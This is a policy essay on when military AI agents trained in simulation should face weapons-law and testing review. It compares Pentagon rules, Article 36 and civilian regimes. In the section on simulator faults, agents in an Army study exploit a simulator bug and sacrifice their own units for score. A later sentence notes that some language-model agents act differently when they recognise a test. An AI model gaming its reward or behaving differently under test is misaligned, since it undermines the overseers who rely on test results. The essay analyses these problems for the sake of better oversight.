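The obvious objection to starting from the software is that armies use so much of it. CSIS writes that its definition would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill". An agent that schedules ammunition deliveries would seem to qualify, as might one that assigns aircraft to maintenance slots. If three senior officials had to approve every such agent, they would have too little time to review missiles.

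The Harvard definition is also broad. According to a review in Lawfare, the analysis extends beyond weapons to technologies such as self-driving cars. That breadth does little harm in a study of accountability, because it creates no paperwork, but it would be burdensome in a rule that made review compulsory.

CSIS's formal definition is narrower than its explanation. It covers agents "capable of selecting and engaging targets without further intervention by a human operator". This excludes the ammunition scheduler, but also a Lavender-like system that sends suggestions to human analysts, even though such a system influences who dies far more than most software does.

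Boulanin and Verbruggen propose a test for surveillance systems that falls between the two. Under it, a system needs review if it collects and processes information used in targeting. People could still disagree about whether this covers weather forecasts and satellite maps, since targeteers use both. A reasonable version for trained policies would require review if the output identifies, ranks or recommends targets. This would include most planning advisers and exclude nearly all office software.

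None of these definitions clearly covers an uninstalled air-combat network. Even CSIS's definition requires the agent to be in a munition or command one, and a simulator contains only simulated munitions. Early review of such a network therefore depends on showing that someone is studying or developing a weapon with it.

### One trained policy in four places

Suppose a contractor trains a policy in a simulator to outmanoeuvre enemy fighters and hold them in its sights. An air force then makes four copies. The first flies a simulated opponent against pilots in a mock cockpit. The second fights the next day's mission a thousand times on a planner's computer, and software around it recommends which enemy flight to attack first. The third flies an armed uncrewed aircraft and fires its gun. The fourth flies an unarmed scout, using the same manoeuvres to keep enemy aircraft in view of a camera,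 and reports their positions.

| Use | Article 36 | Directive 3000.09 and US legal review | What people could dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparring opponent | Probably no review | Probably neither applies | Whether purpose or capability decides |
| Planning adviser | Review as a means of warfare, if it helps to choose targets | Probably neither applies | Whether its advice is part of targeting |
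| Armed uncrewed aircraft | Review as part of a weapon system | Both apply, with senior review if the aircraft is autonomous and not exempt | How precisely an operator has selected the targets |
| Unarmed scout | Review as a means, if its reports feed into targeting | The directive excludes unarmed platforms, and a legal review is unlikely | Whether a data link makes it part of another weapon |

The sparring opponent hurts nobody and affects offensive capability only through the pilots it trains, which is hardly a direct impact. The capability test that the chair recorded in the UN talks applies to whole systems, and a mock cockpit and a network cannot attack anyone, even if the network file is identical to the one in the armed aircraft. The sparring copy should therefore not need review under either test, unless the air force already plans to install it in something armed.

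The two sets of rules differ most on the planning adviser. If it recommends which enemy flight to attack, Buchan's reasoning about Lavender applies and a treaty party should review it. An adviser that recommends only a route is closer to the navigation software that he excludes. Many plans would contain both kinds of advice, and reviewing only part of the program would be odd. American lawyers could avoid the problem because, on the usual reading, a program that advises a human is not a weapon system.

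Everyone agrees that the armed aircraft needs legal review. The dispute is over senior review, which depends on how precisely an operator has selected the targets. In an example from Just Security's article that shows how uncertain this can be, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one under the original order. Enemy fighters scatter much faster than tanks, so the same uncertainty would often arise with the armed copy of the contractor's agent.

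The scout is an easy case as long as a person reads its reports. If engineers linked it to a missile battery that automatically fired at whatever the scout was tracking, the two would form one weapon system under Buchan's reasoning about Iron Dome, because nothing would intervene between the tracking and the firing. The directive's exclusion for unarmed platforms should not apply, since the combined system is armed. The trained policy would be unchanged, and the scout itself would still carry no weapon.

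### When the purpose changes

These four uses can also follow one another. In *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, Black and Darken (2024) describe agents they train at the Naval Postgraduate School in Atlatl, a deliberately simple, turn-based combat simulation. They hope eventually to build an agent with superhuman skill that could advise military planners. In their design, a "commander" network sets goals for a "manager", which sets goals for an "operator" that moves a single unit. They do not propose installing any of this in a weapon, and they do not expect AI to replace human judgement in the foreseeable future.

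A network trained in such a simple game would be useless in a real vehicle without a lot of retraining. But Black and Darken plan to move their framework to a more realistic simulation, and another team might one day adapt the lowest level of a later version to steer an armed ground robot. Several rules could then apply.

Buchan treats a weapon, means or method as new under Article 36 after a material change. Software that passively defends a state's own networks needs a new review if engineers modify it to follow attackers back into their own networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not. Installing a wargaming agent in an armed robot is plainly a material change. The duty to review should begin before installation, when the state starts to study that use.

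The Department of Defense has several relevant provisions:

- The services must arrange legal reviews when they intend to modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system.
- A non-autonomous weapon that becomes autonomous through modification needs senior approval, unless an exemption applies.
- For exempt systems, acquisition guidance must require a written record of that decision, which should be made before formal development and again before fielding.
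- Commanders in the field may not modify an exempt weapon to operate outside its exemption without specific approval.

Together these provisions should cover the armed robot, even if it is only semi-autonomous. But they all apply to the weapon that receives the software. The office that built the wargame has no duty to tell anyone that another team has copied its agent, and a reviewer who sees only a request to modify a robot may not learn where the agent came from.

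A policy's origin in simulation could matter a great deal. Atlatl currently scores agents on kills, losses and control of urban areas, so an agent can learn to hold a town without gaining or losing points for what happens to the people who live there. The ICRC's *Legal reviews of weapons, means and methods of warfare involving artificial intelligence*, a blog post that does not state the organisation's official position, lists 16 matters for reviewers to consider. One is "normative inversion", which includes software that in effect assumes anyone may be attacked, when the law presumes that people are civilians. A simulation that contains only two armies could easily teach that assumption. The post also suggests assessing whether a state can set thresholds for additional review, but does not claim that the law requires this.

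A change from sparring opponent to planning adviser is even easier to miss. Suppose a squadron has practised against the contractor's agent for a year, and its planners begin asking it which enemy flight to attack first. Nobody has bought anything or modified an aircraft. In a state bound by Article 36, the squadron may have adopted a new means of warfare, but its lawyers will find out only if somebody tells them. An American squadron would probably have nothing to report under Directive 3000.09, because neither use involves a weapon system.

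## Whether a later review can find faults acquired in simulation

The officials and lawyers who review a finished weapon depend on test results and do not search a neural network for faults themselves. But according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), the performance of military AI can be difficult to evaluate.

If testing before fielding reveals the harmful behaviors an agent learned in simulation, reviewing the early work adds little. Limited evidence suggests that tests should catch faults that occur often or appear as soon as the agent is used with real equipment. They are much less likely to catch rare ones. The Pentagon has also made deep cuts to the office that judges whether its weapons tests are adequate.

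### Faults that a simulator can teach

The Army study by Goecks and colleagues contains an early account of faults acquired in simulation. The team trained "artificial commanders" to direct a brigade-sized attack across a wadi, a desert riverbed that vehicles could cross at only a few points. It built the scenario in both an adapted version of the commercial strategy game StarCraft II and OpSim, a military planning simulator.

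In early experiments, an agent exploited a simulator error that let armoured units cross impassable terrain. Reinforcement learning has no built-in way to identify such an exploit as cheating. In the StarCraft II version, the force earned 10 points for crossing the wadi. Goecks and colleagues warn that developers often miss such behaviour during training and discover it only when they carefully examine the trained policy.

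A field trial would expose this fault the first time a tank got stuck. But the team wants its agents to help commanders plan, and a planning adviser may never have a field trial. A staff officer would probably notice a route through a ravine, but would find it much harder to spot a plan that worked only because the simulator's tanks climbed hills slightly too fast.

An agent can also learn to sacrifice friendly forces when doing so raises its score. In OpSim, the agent gained 1 point for destroying an enemy unit and lost 1 for losing its own. It also lost 0.01 points per kilometre from its destination at every time step. A force held up 10 kilometres away would lose 0.1 points per step, so ten steps of delay would lower the score as much as losing a unit. Goecks and colleagues report that their trained policies would give up units for a higher final score, which a human commander might not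 accept. They penalised losses but found the penalty hard to balance against the other goals.

The OpSim agent's average results do not reveal faults it may have acquired in simulation. After 212,000 simulated battles over 44 hours, the team fixed the agent's parameters and ran it through 100 more. On average, it lost 0.4 units per battle and destroyed 8.4 enemy units, while a program that followed rules written by military experts lost about 4 and destroyed 5.4. A reviewer who saw only these figures would correctly conclude that the agent usually protects its own side better, but would not learn when it stops doing so.

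Agents may also come to rely on information that real equipment does not supply, such as the exact positions provided in the AlphaDogfight contest. Dantas and colleagues measured how much such information can help. They trained networks to copy a Brazilian Air Force pilot who had flown a "pop-up attack" 30 times in an F-16 simulator. In this attack, an aircraft climbs from low altitude, rolls and dives on a ground target. An aircraft has to estimate or compute nine of the networks' 16 inputs, including velocities and accelerations, rather than read them from an instrument.

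With all 16 inputs, the best network accounted for 97% of the variation in the pilot's control movements. Without the nine, it accounted for 67%. A simpler network with no memory of earlier moments fell from 73% to 32%. Dantas and colleagues trained a separate network for each set of inputs, so no network lost inputs it had been trained to use. An agent that trained with all 16 and then lost nine in flight might do worse. The experiment used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and nobody tested the networks on an aircraft, so it is only indirect evidence about combat agents.

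In the same experiment, the team used another network to generate synthetic recordings of the manoeuvre. When the inputs were complete, adding these recordings made every network worse, and adding 150 recordings cut the simpler network's figure from 73% to 40%. When inputs were missing, the extra recordings sometimes helped. Synthetic data can therefore teach a network patterns that are absent from the recordings it is supposed to reproduce, although such data is not harmful in itself.

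### Evidence from flights and recent experiments

The best evidence that skills learned in simulation transfer to the real world comes from real aircraft. Air Combat Evolution and Centaur both put agents trained in simulation into fighters, and the safety pilots on the X-62A never had to switch the AI off during its dogfights. A well-prepared agent can fly and manoeuvre despite the simulation-to-reality gap.

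Early flights should also expose many simulator errors. If a simulator underestimates drag or leaves out a delay in the controls, the error affects every flight, so testers need only a few flights to see it. The team can then correct the simulator and retrain. This is a strong argument for relying on later review. However, the public accounts describe a few successful flights and give no measured failure rate, so they are little help in assessing faults that appear only in unusual conditions.

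Expert review inside the simulator can also work. In their reinforcement learning work, Dantas and colleagues at first rewarded each aircraft for its own position. The agents pursued conflicting goals and left the formation uncovered. The team noticed this in preliminary tests and switched to a reward for the whole formation. It then compared four training algorithms, running each one five times for 500,000 steps. Brazilian fighter pilots watched recordings of the best agents and recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training.

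But those agents fought opponents that never adapted, and the team acknowledges that the agents may have learned to beat only a predictable enemy. Pilots who watched the recordings would have seen sensible tactics whether or not this had happened. The team also validated the behaviour by expert opinion rather than against real flight data.

### How many trials it takes to find a fault

Suppose a fault appears in a fraction p of engagements, and trials are independent. The chance of seeing it at least once in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault that appears once in 10,000 engagements, the chance of seeing it in 300 live trials is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 3%.

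| How often the fault appears | Chance of seeing it in 300 live trials | Chance of seeing it in 100,000 simulated trials, if the simulator reproduces its cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 63% |

A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If testers see no failures in 300 trials, the true failure rate could still be close to 1% at 95% confidence, because an agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300. Even if all 21 of the X-62A's flights counted as clean trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 13% by the same calculation.

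For a 95% chance of seeing the 1-in-10,000 fault, testers would need about 30,000 live engagements, or 3,000 flights at ten engagements each. Uncrewed aircraft might make larger test programmes possible. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test safety rules to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, partly because the risk to human life differs from that of crewed aircraft. But even a programme of 3,000 engagements, ten times as many as in the example, would give only a 26% chance of seeing the fault.

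How much a rare fault matters depends on its consequences. An agent that loses one extra dogfight in 10,000 is hardly a concern, since missiles miss far more often than that, but one that fires on an airliner once in 10,000 engagements should not enter service. A fault rate estimated from tests also applies to combat only if combat resembles the tests. An enemy who found the cause of a rare fault could trigger it on purpose, and every aircraft carrying the same version would be vulnerable.

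Rare faults often have specific causes. Testers who suspect one can deliberately set up the conditions for it and may see the fault within a few flights, so a good guess can save thousands of ordinary trials. The developers are best placed to guess because they know what the simulator and the reward function left out. Training logs would help later testers make similar guesses.

### Simulator validation

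Simulated trials take so little effort that testers can run enough of them to make the statistics look much better. Black, for example, compared his wargaming agents over 100,000 games per model. But a simulator can reveal a fault only if it reproduces the fault's cause. A simulator that contains no airliners will never show an agent attacking one, however many engagements testers run.

As a hypothetical example, suppose testers examine 1,000 agents, 200 of which have a serious fault that appears once in 10,000 engagements, and the simulator reproduces the cause in 70% of those 200. If every agent fights 100,000 simulated engagements, testers will find the fault in about 140 agents and miss it in the other 60, because the simulator doesn't reproduce its cause in them. About 7% of the 860 agents that pass will therefore have the fault. Running a million simulated engagements per agent would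 not lower that figure, and adding 300 live trials per agent would expose only about two of the remaining 60.

Everything therefore depends on the 70%, which in practice nobody knows. Simulator validation is the attempt to find out, by checking that a simulator matches the real world closely enough for a stated use. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) contains the Pentagon's rules for simulators that support operational tests, in which independent testers try a weapon under realistic conditions, and live-fire tests of how well weapons do damage and survive it. The process has several steps:

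1. Testers state what they will use the simulator for and how much error they can accept.
2. A validation plan lists the conditions to cover and the outputs to compare with live results.
3. Testers collect live data under matching conditions and measure the differences.
4. The test organisation formally approves the simulator for that use, which the Pentagon calls accreditation, or declines to.

Approval of a simulator for one use does not carry over to another. No one may validate a simulator with the data used to build it, because it will naturally match the results it was fitted to. Where no live data exists, testers must explain the limits of the simulated results and may be unable to approve the simulator for those conditions. They must also estimate random error, which shrinks as the number of runs grows, and systematic error, such as that caused by a wrong drag figure, which more runs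 do not reduce.

These rules are sensible, but they apply only to simulations that supply official test results in place of live data. A company that trains an agent in its own simulator does not have to validate that simulator under this manual unless testers later use it for such results. Testers could therefore carefully validate one simulator while the one used to train the agent goes unexamined.

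Ordinary validation may also miss the errors that matter most for reinforcement learning. Testers compare the simulator with reality at selected points, but an agent trains over millions of steps and tends to learn whatever scores well, including behavior that works better in the simulator than it would in reality. The simulator could match live data at every point the testers chose and still contain the error the agent exploits.

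### Judging an agent in the simulator that trained it

A high score in the training simulator is weak evidence that an agent will do well elsewhere, because the agent was trained to score highly there. Choosing between versions by score adds to the problem. Goecks and colleagues evaluated the saved version with the highest average reward, which is a normal way to find the most skilful agent but could equally favour one that exploits an error in the simulator.

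Training also changes which faults remain. If a habit lowers the agent's score in the simulator, further training tends to remove it. The habits that remain are more likely to be ones that don't lower the score, either because the simulator does not reproduce their consequences or because the reward function ignores them. Testers who use the same simulator and look only at the score will tend to miss these habits, so the 70% in the example is probably too optimistic for the simulator that trained the agent.

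Testing an agent on new scenarios in the same simulator can show whether it has merely memorised its training fights, but cannot reveal an error in the flight model, because every scenario contains the same error.

### Ways to make testing more independent

Supporters of later review can reasonably reply that testers do not have to use the developer's simulator and have several other ways to find faults.

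**Separate simulators.** In the example, 60 faulty agents passed the first simulator. A second simulator whose errors were unrelated to the first's, and which reproduced the cause in 70% of cases, would expose 42 of them. The share of faulty agents among those that passed would fall from 7% to about 2%. But simulators often share components. For example, the AlphaDogfight teams and the Swiss team behind the fighter agents for pilot training all used JSBSim. If both simulators use the same flight model and the error is in that model, the second won't expose the fault.

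Testers can train an adversarial opponent to make the agent fail, instead of waiting for a failure to turn up. This opponent might find in hours a rare weakness that ordinary trials would miss for years. Goecks and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning can also help developers detect and fix faults in simulators, because learning agents find loopholes. Adversarial testing cannot find a weakness whose cause is missing from the simulator, and much of the search may go to unrealistic situations.

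Hardware tests, which run the agent on its real flight computer and then in the air, reduce dependence on simulation. Lockheed's problem with a different graphics processor is the sort of fault they catch early. They work best on faults that appear often, since each trial is slow and expensive.

Engineers can surround a trained policy with conventional software that overrides it at runtime, for example by preventing the aircraft from flying below a set altitude. In the Brazilian agents, the learned part controlled only the engagement, and Dantas and colleagues found that this kept the system easier to inspect. Limits like these can contain a fault that nobody has found, which testing cannot do. But engineers can only write limits for dangers they can specify and sensors can detect. An altitude limit is simple, but a rule against firing on civilian aircraft works only if the jet can recognise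 them.

Together these methods make a much better case for later review than live trials alone. They leave a narrower set of faults, mainly rare ones that depend on something every simulator omitted and that no runtime limit covers. Testers are most likely to find those faults if they know how the developers trained the agent. This supports involving testers early, or at least telling them what the developers knew, more than it supports having senior officials approve research.

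### Pentagon rules on testing AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI, addresses part of the problem. It requires a set of test data that shares nothing with the training data and that developers never see. Testers must document unexpected behaviour and support ways to return a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode. They should also seek contracts that give them access to trained parameters, training data and training methods.

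However, the manual as issued in December 2024 focuses on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, such as images of tanks. It "does not apply to reinforcement learning", the method behind most of the combat agents described so far, or to generative AI and other advanced types of AI. The Pentagon planned to extend it once testing procedures for those methods had matured.

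Its approach would also need some adaptation. Testers can withhold a set of photographs from the company that trains an image classifier. But an agent that learns by reinforcement generates its own experience inside a simulator, so to keep the test independent, testers would have to withhold an entire simulator, or at least a different model of the enemy and the surroundings.

Such agents must still be tested despite the exclusion, because the duties in Directive 3000.09 apply whatever method produced the software. The Pentagon has also issued newer guidance on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still working on a system. It published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025) in February 2025, the *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (Department of Defense, 2025)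 in May, and a guidebook on autonomous systems that covers the directive (Department of Defense, 2025) in September. But guidebooks mainly offer advice, which a programme office under pressure to deliver can set aside more easily than a binding requirement.

A further difficulty is that some language-model agents behave differently when they recognise a test, which would make a clean test record weaker evidence.

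### The operational testing office after the cuts

Much of this work needs specialists, and the Pentagon's central testing office now has fewer of them. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to assess independently whether weapons work. The services run most tests. For programmes on its oversight list, the office approves test plans, analyses the results and reviews plans for validating simulators.

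In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it had 94 people before the cut, 82 of them civilians. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts authorised posts rather than people, so its figures show a larger cut. According to GAO figures cited in a letter to Hegseth from Senator Warren's office (2026), authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and the number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 to 173. The letter puts the budget cut at almost 80%.

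Hegseth argued that the office duplicated other work and slowed the delivery of weapons, and that cutting its staff would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the cuts might lower the quality of the office's second opinions but might not reduce safety. Their view is plausible for familiar weapons, which the services know how to test, but less reassuring for agents trained by reinforcement learning, because the Pentagon's own manual had no settled procedures for them.

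GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), based on an audit from January to June, gives some early evidence of the effects. A work stoppage on a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, and the auditors found that the staff cuts limit how widely and deeply it can oversee testing. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, some of the remaining staff have had to take on programmes outside their expertise. These problems make a missed fault more likely, though they don't prove that a dangerous weapon has got through.

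In December 2025 GAO reported that the Pentagon's testing rules for most major weapons spending largely failed to reflect good practice on involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the senator's letter, it had carried out none of the 13 by August 2026.

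In August, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the testing office had removed all its public reports from its website. Those reports would have been one of the few ways for outsiders to check whether operational testing was finding faults in AI-enabled weapons.

The gap may be widest for weapons that the Pentagon wants quickly. Its "middle tier" of acquisition lets programmes skip some of the usual steps to field new equipment sooner. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that the testing office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes in February 2026. Staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. An updated agent for an existing jet might suit the middle tier well, and the senior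 officials asked to approve it could then have only the service's own account of how well it had been tested.

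## How civilian rules treat AI developed in simulation or used only in-house

Tests before fielding can miss rare faults, which is one reason to check an agent earlier. Civilian regulators have faced a similar choice about when to check cars, medical devices, laboratory organisms and commercial AI. They mostly leave work alone while it stays inside a computer, and start checking when somebody wants to try the result in the outside world. For a weapon, the same approach would usually mean a check well before Directive 3000.09 requires one.

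| Rules | Trigger | What developers can do before it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Sale, first use or a real-world test | Train and test in a simulator | In force and amended in July, with duties for high-risk systems postponed |
| California's SB 53 | Release of a frontier model, or extensive use of it in-house | Train the model and try it out | Signed in September 2025 |
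| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Release, for the detailed report | Use the model in-house, with general risk assessment and incident reports | Voluntary, and the Act's coverage of in-house use is unsettled |
| Automated vehicles | A test on public roads, then approval of the vehicle | Simulate, and drive on private tracks | New UN rules adopted in June 2026 |
| US medical devices | A decision to develop a design, then human trials and sale | Concept and feasibility work | Guidance on advance approval of changes final since August 2025 |
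| US biology rules | A funding proposal with plans to make or modify a dangerous organism | Design organisms on a computer | Issued in July 2026, with agency guidance due by mid-January |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts an AI system on the market or into service (Article 2(8)). But in the current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 60a* shows that the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment". A company can therefore train an agent through millions of simulated runs without having to report it to anyone under the Act. Its duties begin when it sells the agent, starts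 using it (even if only in-house) or tests it in real-world conditions.

If Air Combat Evolution had been a civilian European project and its agents had counted as high-risk, the simulated dogfights would have needed no approval. Before the first AI flights in December 2022, however, the developers would have had to write a plan covering the tests' purpose, location and duration, and how people would monitor them. Directive 3000.09 required no senior review at that point.

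The July 2026 amendments did not change this line. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) widened the range of products that companies may test in the real world without joining a "regulatory sandbox", where an authority supervises trials of new AI. For products such as cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws, each member state may now decide whether to allow these tests. A state that allows them must first notify the European Commission of its rules, and developers must agree a testing plan with a national authority. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, so for now a developer who moves from simulation to real-world testing still avoids many of the duties that legislators meant to impose at that stage.

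The EU AI Act does not apply to an agent built only for combat. Article 2(3) excludes systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever develops them. Recital 24 calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. That leaves Article 36 of Additional Protocol I and national weapons reviews, which states begin at very different times.

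The exclusion depends on how people use the software. A company that sold the same collision-avoidance system to an air force and a civilian drone maker would have to comply with the Act, although the Act would not restrict the air force's use of the system. A police force that borrowed a military system would also bring it under the Act. A commentary on Verfassungsblog warns that national security, which the Act excludes, is hard to distinguish from public security in practice.

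A defence ministry could borrow the testing plan requirement, but it would lose much of the benefit. Civilian developers have to agree their plans with an authority that isn't trying to acquire the product. A ministry would probably approve its own plan, since it could hardly share the details of a secret trial with a civilian office.

### Frontier models used inside the company

Developers use some AI systems only in-house. Before releasing their newest frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use them to write code and run experiments. An army might similarly use AI as a planning adviser or practice opponent without ever installing it in a weapon.

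California's SB 53 is one of the few laws that mention internal use of AI. According to Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), large developers must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, and must review their assessments when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule (Mayer Brown, 2025). The California Legislature's bill text provides for confidential submission of these summaries.

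The law does not define "extensively", so a company can decide for itself when it has gone from trying out a model to relying on it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. Kwon and Casper add that the state has no independent way to verify the summaries.

They give the example of a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system could be much more capable, but if the company judged each change to be minor, it would have had nothing to disclose. A self-play run that stores successive versions could escape notice in the same way.

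New York's RAISE Act is nearly identical but requires large developers to register with the state. Officials will therefore know which companies to question, but not which models those companies are running. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds that developers still have no standard procedure for reporting on models they use internally.

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that lawyers have not settled whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use at all. The best argument for coverage is that "putting into service" includes a company's own use. An argument against coverage is that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used solely for research, development or prototyping before release (CMS, 2026). Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life,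 but they owe regulators a detailed report only when they place the model on the market. Until then, Kwon and Casper write, officials mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

Companies can use a model internally for months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so with GPT-4 for about six months. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April and released it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Delaney and colleagues think these periods have become shorter, although companies often do not disclose them.

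Quarterly reporting is less useful when models are used internally for shorter periods. A model could be used internally for six weeks and released to the public between two reports. A policy that takes a few hours to train could go through hundreds of versions in the same quarter. Delaney and colleagues propose instead that developers write a new risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

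Companies may never release some models. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly answered the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release.

A rule triggered by internal use would cover some agents that weapons reviews tend to miss, such as a squadron's sparring opponent that has gradually become its planning adviser. But SB 53 would be a poor template. It covers only developers who train with enormous amounts of computing power, which would exclude nearly all the combat agents described so far. It also defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and an agent could exceed the damage threshold in normal combat use by shooting down a dozen modern fighters. Finally, a Pentagon laboratory might report only to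 the Pentagon, whereas California's companies report to a government they do not control.

### Vehicles and credible simulators

California requires a company to get a state permit before testing a driverless car on public roads, but not before testing it in simulation or on a private track. The requirement protects people who never agreed to take part in the test. A similar rule for weapons would apply when an agent first flew in shared airspace or near bystanders, whatever stage the programme had reached.

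New United Nations rules require more evidence about the simulator itself. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers seeking approval must present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also keep monitoring their vehicles on the road.

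UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure their virtual testing tools "meet strict credibility criteria". Manufacturers also need audited safety management covering the system's full life cycle. A companion proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), combines simulation with tests on tracks and real roads. Autonomous Vehicle International expected the regulation to take effect about a month after its adoption. GlobalAutoRegs reports that officials were still refining guidance on applying the regulation, including how to judge a simulator's credibility, for a meeting in September.

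Under these rules, a manufacturer gets little credit for a billion simulated miles without a crash unless it shows that the simulator resembles the road closely enough. The rules may have the same gap as the Pentagon's. Their credibility criteria concern test environments, so a manufacturer might not have to defend a separate simulator that it used for training. An auditor could still ask about that simulator, because the audited safety processes cover development as well as testing.

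Road simulators are far easier to validate than combat simulators. Engineers can compare a simulated junction with recordings of thousands of real ones, but no air force has recordings of thousands of battles against its current enemy. Military software must also withstand enemies who search it for weaknesses, a problem cars don't face from pedestrians. The Pentagon approves weapons that it is itself waiting to receive, whereas the authority that approves a car is not the customer.

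A safety case for a weapon would have to distinguish the harm the weapon is meant to cause from harm to civilians and friendly forces. That seems manageable, since the officials who conduct senior reviews already examine risks to non-targets.

### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to keep a design file for medical devices that run on software, and to document the design before anyone tries it on a patient. It exempts companies conducting human trials from many of its manufacturing rules, but not from the design rules. The design rules apply once a company decides to develop a particular design, so they don't cover early concept and feasibility work. For a combat agent, the nearest equivalent would be the decision to build a version for a particular aircraft, which could come long before Milestone B.

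The FDA also has a way to handle retraining. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of an AI-enabled device can include a plan for future changes in its application. The plan describes the intended modifications and how the maker will assess them, as the law firm Knobbe Martens explains. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new marketing application for each, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). Some modifications still need a new application, and the guidance has no legal force.

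The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. A change does not count as a "substantial modification" if the provider planned for it in its first assessment.

Senior officials could use such a plan for the imaginary armed jet whose contractor wanted to retrain it. They might approve in advance new training opponents, corrections to the flight model and small adjustments to the reward weights, provided each new version passed a fixed set of simulated and live tests. A new kind of target or sensor, or a switch from the "conservative shooter" weights to the "aggressive shooter" weights, would require another senior review. Officials and contractors would then have less reason to argue about what "substantially" means in Directive 3000.09, and a safety fix could reach squadrons within days.

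Everything would depend on the tests in the plan, which could miss a rare fault. Many small permitted changes could also add up to a large one, so testers would need to compare each version with both its immediate predecessor and the version that officials originally approved.

A plan like this suits medicine better than war. A tumour scanner will probably have the same job next year, so its maker can predict most of the changes it will want to make. An enemy will look for tactics that the agent handles badly, so the most urgent change may be one that nobody listed. Injuries are also judged differently, because every injury from a faulty scanner counts against it, while weapons testers have to decide which injuries a lawful attack would cause.

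The FDA also has the advantage of neither building nor buying the devices it reviews, and doctors and patients can report problems to it directly. A pilot who noticed a fault in a classified weapon could tell only people with the right clearance, many of whom might work for the organisation that chose the weapon.

### Organisms designed on a computer

US biology rules directly address dangerous designs that exist only as data. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bans federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in specified ways. Agencies may fund research that could have such results only after an independent body has reviewed it. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even when scientists use it to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country,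 institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The White House will also convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI, as Nextgov reported in *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

Additional requirements apply when a funding proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous agent based on a computer design. Before applying, the lead scientist must declare in writing whether the research falls under the rules. If it might, the scientist and a review committee at the institution prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. An agency that wants to fund the project then sends a fuller assessment to the independent body, which should respond within 90 days where feasible.

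That body may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that the rules did not apply. If a project unexpectedly moves into prohibited research, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours.

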